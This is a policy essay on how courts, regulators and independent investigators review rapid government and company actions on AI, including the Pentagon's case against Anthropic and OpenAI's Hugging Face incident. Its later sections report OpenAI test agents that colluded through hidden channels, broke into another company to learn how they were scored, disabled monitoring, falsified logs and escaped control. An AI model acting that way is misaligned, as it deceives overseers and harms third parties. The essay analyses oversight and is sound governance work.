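Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is more plausible than the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off in mid-operation. A company that trains a model decides which requests the model will refuse, and testers may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

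The legal disagreement was about the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the act required ill intent because it was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that to manipulate something can simply mean to arrange or control it skillfully. A supplier could therefore be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, strongly criticizes the ruling.

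Henderson replied that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor that can and will enforce a limit on its product becomes a risk as soon as the Pentagon considers the limit unreasonable. The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", usually takes its meaning from the items before it, and this list starts with sabotage.

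The two courts' rulings conflict only in part. The courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on the government-wide ban or the ban on commercial activity, which were the hardest measures to defend. The rulings do conflict on whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. According to Stanciuc, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. But Lin's main finding concerned the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute, which the majority's finding doesn't fully address.

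They also disagreed about procedure. The majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, while Lin thought the company should have heard the case against it beforehand. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling that the Pentagon had to warn Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labeling it a Chinese military company. But the court left Hesai's label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

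The D.C. Circuit's ruling fits the pattern of wartime deference on statutes that Howell and Ahmed found, because the judges stressed the need for deference on national security and read an ambiguous word in the government's favor. One case can't confirm the pattern, and the majority also rejected the constitutional claims.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also relied on the conflict with Lin's ruling. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20,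 Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What Anthropic lost while it waited

In the first month, before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar yearly contract moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a rival model. An Anthropic executive estimated that the full set of measures would cut the company's defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

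The government pointed out that the company's revenue and value grew during the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. The growth does show that an early injunction can prevent most of the damage, at least for a company whose business is mainly outside government.

After the D.C. Circuit's April decision, contractors could use Claude on civilian projects but not on Pentagon ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the court ruled, even though the case was fast-tracked.

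If Anthropic wins, it will recover the right to compete for contracts that its rivals now hold. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. Anthropic is not seeking damages in either lawsuit, and neither can lead to punishment for the officials involved. The D.C. Circuit's distinction between financial and other harm is therefore less reassuring here, because courts usually tolerate financial harm during a case on the grounds that a later payment can repair it, and these cases offer no such payment.

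The measures also gave the secretary leverage over other suppliers that no ruling can take back. Lin called them an attempt to make "a public example" of Anthropic, probably aimed at other AI companies. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier negotiating with the Pentagon in March 2026 could see what had happened to Anthropic after it refused, and had to decide long before either court gave its main ruling.

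There may also have been a milder way to address the Pentagon's worry about tampering. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on without the government's prior approval. The rule would not have given the Pentagon the unrestricted contract it wanted, but it addressed the specific danger described in Michael's memo without calling anyone a threat to national security.

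### The June export order

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 was much faster than the designation. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, compared with three days under the Pentagon's ultimatum. Commerce lifted the order on July 1.

The government's case for urgency rests on former White House adviser David Sacks's account that Fable 5's safeguards had a dangerous gap. If he was right, there were good reasons to act within hours. A method of getting past safeguards can spread quickly among users, and a public hearing might have drawn attention to it. Withdrawing a model is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power grid. An official who waited for a judge and then saw such an attack would have struggled to explain the delay.

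The critics dispute both the danger and the method. Anthropic considered the gap minor, and the letter gave it too little information to answer the charge or fix the gap with any confidence. Customers had no warning, and Constantin notes that developers in India lost access to the models overnight because of a decision they had no say in.

The public evidence doesn't settle who was right about the danger. Even if Sacks was right, the emergency can excuse only the lack of a hearing before the order, because nobody could exploit the weakness once the models went offline that first evening. Over the next nineteen days, the department could have presented its evidence, in private if necessary, and let somebody outside the department examine it.

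The designation has the same flaw, because Hegseth made it "effective immediately" but said in the same post that the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that justified denying Anthropic a warning. Chilean officials labeled purchases urgent when auditors rarely checked the claim, and American officials may also claim urgency when review is unlikely.

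### How far export law shuts out the courts

No court ruled on the June order, mainly because it ended too soon. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures seventeen days after Anthropic sued, so a similar injunction in June would have come at about the time the department lifted the order. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order sooner, but a company negotiating to get its products back has reason not to sue the officials it is negotiating with.

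The law also made a suit less attractive. People who challenge a federal decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges cancel a decision that is unlawful, badly reasoned or made without the required procedure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts almost everything officials do under that act from the 1946 law's rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review. The main exception is for civil penalties, which officials can impose only after a formal hearing.

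Courts can still hear some challenges despite the exemption. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims, and section 4821 does not mention them. A company can also argue that officials acted wholly outside the power Congress gave them. In 1992, a federal appeals court relied on the availability of both kinds of claim when it upheld a similar exemption in an older export law.

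The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2022 to consider whether the department had exceeded its powers, but it required a plain violation of the statute and ruled against the company. The Supreme Court has since compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football.

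The table applies these rules to the grounds on which Anthropic challenged the designation.

| Ground of challenge | California, on the designation | D.C. Circuit, on the designation | Against the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for speech | Won | Lost | Possible, with evidence of motive |
| No notice or hearing | Won | Lost | Possible, but real urgency is a good defense |
| Action beyond the statute | Won | Lost, 2 to 1 | Possible only for a plain violation |
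| Poor reasons or skipped steps | Won | Lost | Excluded by section 4821 |

The most promising legal argument in June was probably that the order went beyond the statute. Export controls apply to sending goods, software or technology abroad, or sharing them with foreigners. A customer who types a question into Claude receives an answer but not the model itself. The Commerce Department had earlier advised companies that letting foreigners use computing power over the internet was not by itself an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

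The doubts that Charlie Bullock of LawAI raised about the order's legality might have been enough to win an ordinary case. Under section 4821, however, a judge who considered the government's reading weak but arguable would probably have had to uphold it. Anthropic could also have disobeyed the order and defended itself in a later prosecution, but willful violations carry up to twenty years in prison, so no sensible executive would test the law this way.

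The June order came less than three months after Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures, and it used export law, under which judges can review much less. A different department issued the order, based on a specific security report, and export law was an obvious tool for a concern about foreign users. These facts make it less likely that officials chose that law to avoid the courts, as the timing might suggest, in the way the Fed used another power in 2023 after Congress had narrowed the old one. Lin's injunction did not deter a second rapid action against the same company, and it may not have been relevant to the officials who took it.

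The Commerce Department's inspector general could still review the June order without a lawsuit. Such a review could establish what the department knew on June 12, which private talks do not.

### Testing the proposed review clauses

Several proposals from 2026 would change how the government makes and defends such decisions. The Atlantic Council wants officials to write up their findings within 48 hours of an emergency order, and wants the order to expire after 30 days. The designation is a rough test of the 48-hour deadline. Hegseth announced it on a Friday evening, and Michael finished his memo the following Monday. Lin inferred that Michael wrote the memo to justify a decision Hegseth had already made public. Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability experiments would predict this kind of justification.

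The memo was still useful because, without it, Anthropic would have found it much harder to prove that the Pentagon had counted the company's press statements against it, and nobody could have corrected the mistake about switching Claude off. Findings written after the act seem to help reviewers more than they restrain officials. A rule should also require the government to send its findings to the company, because Anthropic didn't see the memo until it had sued.

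The 30-day limit would not have affected the June order, which lasted only nineteen days. A seven-day limit would have forced the Commerce Department to decide on June 19, and again on June 26, whether it still had grounds to keep the models offline. The designation had no end date, so a 30-day limit would have made it lapse on April 2 unless Hegseth renewed it. That date was a week after Lin's injunction, so he would have had to defend the renewal after she had issued her findings. The 45-day renewals of the NSA's surveillance program had their greatest effect when new officials had to sign. An expiry clause would therefore work better if a second official or a judge had to approve each renewal.

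The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants companies to have access to the courts. For export orders, this would require removing or narrowing the exemption in section 4821, and the table above shows how much that would add. But Anthropic had full access to the courts over the designation and is still shut out of the Pentagon. A right to sue would also have been of limited use in June unless a judge had to act within days.

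Access is most valuable when the law also sets a deadline and a standard of proof. Judges could decide the steel seizure case within weeks because it depended on a question of law, but a dispute over a model's safeguards will usually need technical evidence. A judge could appoint an independent expert to test the model, which would probably be faster than an exchange of sworn statements.

The FRONTIER bill would give the government an emergency authority written for AI. This would be an advantage over the June order because officials would no longer have to stretch export law to cover a chatbot. But judges usually uphold orders issued under broad statutes, so if the bill defines an emergency loosely, there will be little to check under its review clause. Congress wrote the 2018 supply-chain law with saboteurs in mind, and within eight years a court applied it to an American company that had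 openly refused a contract term.

Canada's experience suggests that an AI statute could usefully include a reasonable-grounds test that judges can apply and a compulsory inquiry whose documents can serve as evidence in court. The statute could require the inquiry after every emergency order, even one that lasts only a few days. That requirement would have applied to the June order, whether or not Anthropic wanted to sue.

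Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders difficult. Still, requiring the government to convince a judge first is the strongest protection against abuse in any of these proposals. It would prevent an official from gaining anything from an order before a court reviewed it, whereas review of the designation came too late to do that.

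An order to withdraw an AI model can be sensible even when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing a model for a week costs its developer and users $100 million, that a successful attack would cost $20 billion, and that withdrawal would prevent the attack. Withdrawal is then worth its cost if the chance of an attack that week is above 0.5 percent. But a judge who had to find a catastrophe more likely than not would refuse the order unless the chance was above 50 percent, so the government would lose in court at any risk between those figures, despite having a good reason to act.

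A lower initial standard of evidence would remove much of this problem. A duty judge could allow a withdrawal for three days if the government showed credible evidence of a serious danger, then require much stronger evidence to extend it. The government would probably have met the lower standard on June 12 if Sacks's account was accurate. Both sides would have had to present their technical evidence by June 15, and Anthropic could have argued that the gap was narrow.

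The proposals also leave officials other ways to pressure AI developers. A rule about blocking models would not have prevented the February designation, which relied on the government's purchasing power and contractors' fear of losing business. If Congress makes it hard to order a model offline but easy to declare its developer a security risk, officials who want to pressure a company will have a clear reason to choose the designation.

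## Reviews of AI companies' own decisions and incidents

AI companies make fast decisions too, and a company that wants an outside review of one usually picks the reviewer itself. Outsiders can force a review only by suing or persuading a prosecutor to act. OpenAI has been through both kinds of review, over the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 and over a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

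### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and on November 21 the company agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. This is the best-known case of an AI company making a drastic decision quickly and then paying for a review, though it wasn't a rapid AI action because it concerned a person rather than an AI system.

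A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale, an American law firm, on December 8. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

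WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but that his conduct did not require it to. The firm criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman answer its concerns. Judge Lin later faulted the Pentagon for similar failings in its action against Anthropic.

That conclusion leaves open whether dismissing him was a good decision, since a board may have sound reasons to remove a chief executive without being obliged to. The committee nevertheless endorsed his return and declared its full confidence in him. The review criticized the hurried dismissal, but the summary does not assess how OpenAI decided to rehire him only four days later. The committee's leaders had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, so a finding against his return would have put them in an awkward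 position.

Directors at other AI companies could learn from this to hear from the accused person before acting. They could also learn that they may lose their own seats if they remove a chief executive. The second lesson is worrying because a board is one of the few bodies that can stop an AI company's management within a day.

### What a lawsuit disclosed

The public never saw the full findings. O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press in March 2024 that OpenAI had not released the full report. In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* article, reported that the investigation had produced no written report. If so, nobody can check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

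Some of the evidence came out in a lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. The dismissal was only part of the background to the case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the board. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* describes the result as a 52-page dossier. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

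This testimony is consistent with WilmerHale's finding about trust, but it took two and a half years for a jury to hear what the directors had distrusted. On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. It found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether the witnesses were right. The judge dismissed Musk's claims.

The judge had also limited what OpenAI's witnesses could say about the company's own review. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), they could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent law firm had carried out an independent investigation. Musk had argued that OpenAI was disclosing confidential legal advice selectively. The judge thought that jurors would need a "mini-trial" on the investigation to judge how much weight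 it deserved. For much the same reason, she excluded the decisions by the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. A private review may help a company with investors and the press, but it carries little weight in court if nobody can question the people who did it.

### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It meant the agents to work separately and in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

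METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to have deep access and to ask which training runs had produced the behavior and whether the developer's fixes would work, and such an investigation could take weeks or months. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation, in which two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, would answer seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI chose the period it would cover, June 26 to July 13, and asked for one of the questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.

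Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also talked to nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

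OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. As a safeguard, the investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions except where marked in the text. One of the marked cuts concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike readers of the WilmerHale summary.

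The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreement also excluded important questions, including how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13, so it fell outside the period the review covered.

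The investigation therefore reviewed the agents but hardly examined the managers. It could not examine when staff first noticed the problem, how quickly they reacted or whether the company was right to stop some of its models afterward. These were the rapid actions on AI in this case, and no outsider had reviewed them by the end of August.

### The attorneys general and the European Commission

In August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, including material on the unreleased model involved, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, two days before METR's report came out.

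California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Politico reporting summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal, citing evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

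Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the state's figures, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. The two counts may define an incident differently, and no court has tested them. If they are comparable, legal compulsion revealed some fifty incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

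An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the incident.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately. For a company of this size, the order and the claim on profits are more serious threats than the penalties.

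The European Commission can act without first going to court. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both could begin that month. This incident began in an internal evaluation of models, including one that OpenAI never meant to release. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the act would not apply to the incident.

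| | Law firm (WilmerHale) | Voluntary investigators (METR and Redwood) | Court (California's suit) | Regulator (European Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the client provides | Records the company agreed to share | Records that a subpoena or judge can compel | Information requests and its own tests of models |
| Independence | Works for the board | Unpaid, but needs the company's consent | Independent judge, though an elected politician brings the case | Independent of the company, with political interests of its own |
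| Publication | Client decides | Investigators publish, and the company may redact | Mostly public, with some sealed records | Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |
| Power to order change | None | None | Orders, penalties and repayment | Fines and limits on sale |
| Speed | Three months | Four weeks | Suit after four months, no ruling yet | No formal investigation by early December |

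The faster reviewers depended most on the company's goodwill. They can still help the slower ones, as the Canadian inquiry helped the courts, because prosecutors can use a detailed early report to decide which records to demand. But companies might stop granting the kind of access METR had if they found that each invited investigation led to a lawsuit.

### Deterrence, learning or publicity

In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also isolated its tests more strictly and tightened their access to networks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a second halt, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's most advanced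 training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff must also make a written, evidence-based case that a model is safe.

These measures go beyond the usual response to an AI failure. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents that a public database had recorded before December 2024. The organization responsible made some statement in 51 percent of the incidents, but only 28 percent led to any reform, 15 percent to a remedy, and 4 percent to the withdrawal of the product or feature. A language model sorted the cases and was right about 87 percent of the actions in a test sample, so the smaller figures are rough. The database also relies on public sources such as news reports, which miss changes that companies make quietly.

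The prospect of official review did not prevent this incident. Before July, OpenAI already had the agreement with California, and on May 28 it had published a Frontier Governance Framework that explained how its practices matched new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026), so it knew that officials might judge its safety work. That prospect may have prevented other incidents, which would leave no trace.

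The new rules address the weaknesses that the agents exploited, which suggests that the company learned from the incident. But agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack, as OpenAI later disclosed. The wider changes came only after the agents had harmed another company and the news was out. Staff may not have understood the earlier signs of trouble, in which case the incident taught them something. If they had understood, publicity or fear of a lawsuit would better explain the timing.

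The September halt is the best evidence that publicity was not the whole explanation, since it followed a smaller lapse than the one in July and interrupted costly work. But by then Alabama had issued its subpoena and Bonta had opened his investigation, so OpenAI may have stopped because it expected to be held responsible for the next failure. That would be deterrence, though it would have started only after a serious incident. Looking at AI companies that had no public incident could help separate these explanations. If they tightened their tests after California sued, deterrence would be the most likely cause.

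California's suit may also lead companies to disclose less. Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including its report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor that had found the same problem and kept quiet would have given prosecutors nothing to quote. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company loses 10 in lawsuits and lost trust if it discloses an incident, and 100 if it conceals one and investigators find out. Concealment then has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. A law that required companies to report serious incidents, with heavy penalties for hiding them, would change this calculation. Without one, companies would avoid disclosure, much as Chilean purchasing officers avoided auctions because auditors checked auctions most closely.

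### Who controls the logs

Reviewers of the CIA's interrogations had to work without videotapes that the agency had destroyed. An AI agent leaves a much fuller record, because the company can save each command the agent issues and much of its written reasoning. The volume of these records used to be an obstacle. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of a word. If the average transcript was 2 million tokens, one person reading full time would need roughly 65 years to read them all.

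METR's investigators did their review in six days because AI agents did most of the reading. Relying on the agents was also the weakest part of their method. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them. A reviewer could reduce this risk by using models from two companies and having people check a random sample of the passages on which the models disagree.

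By making records easier to read, AI could change what reviewers are able to ask. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes this argument about government agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. He calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand its decisions and see who made them. Courts have usually settled for checking that an agency followed its procedures, partly because they could not master the technical record. Caputo thinks AI could let judges, legislators and the public question that record directly, with much less effort.

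He would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems, instead of simply trusting the agencies' expertise. AI companies could keep similar dossiers, and METR's investigators would have saved time if a complete one had existed in July. But an audit protects the public only if somebody has to act on it. Xiao and colleagues cite a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their AI hiring tools but not to fix the problems the audits find.

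The reliability of a dossier or log depends on who keeps it, and in July that was OpenAI. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked for more and received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant message board activity. But many transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators believed they had only a little over 90 percent of the activity itself.

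Other reviewers could copy this test. If a company withheld the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages, a reviewer who checked 50 messages at random would miss the gap only about once in 200 tries. The test fails if the company has also edited the messages, since both sets of records come from it. An outside custodian could help by collecting a digital fingerprint of the logs every day, which is a short code computed from the files that almost any edit would change. The custodian could then detect later editing without reading the logs, so the company would not have to reveal trade secrets or customers' conversations.

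Fingerprints would not catch a record that was false from the start. Some agents had learned to make the log show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found at least 96 transcripts where this had happened. These cases were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A company therefore needs to record what its agents do from a separate system that the agents can't reach.

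Courts can already obtain very large sets of logs, but only when somebody sues. In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI ordered it to produce sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, with measures to protect users' privacy, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows such cases. Nobody is likely to sue over a security alarm that staff wrongly dismissed within thirty minutes if no harm followed. To review such cases, an auditor would need a legal right to sample those logs at random, and the company would need a duty to keep them until the audit.
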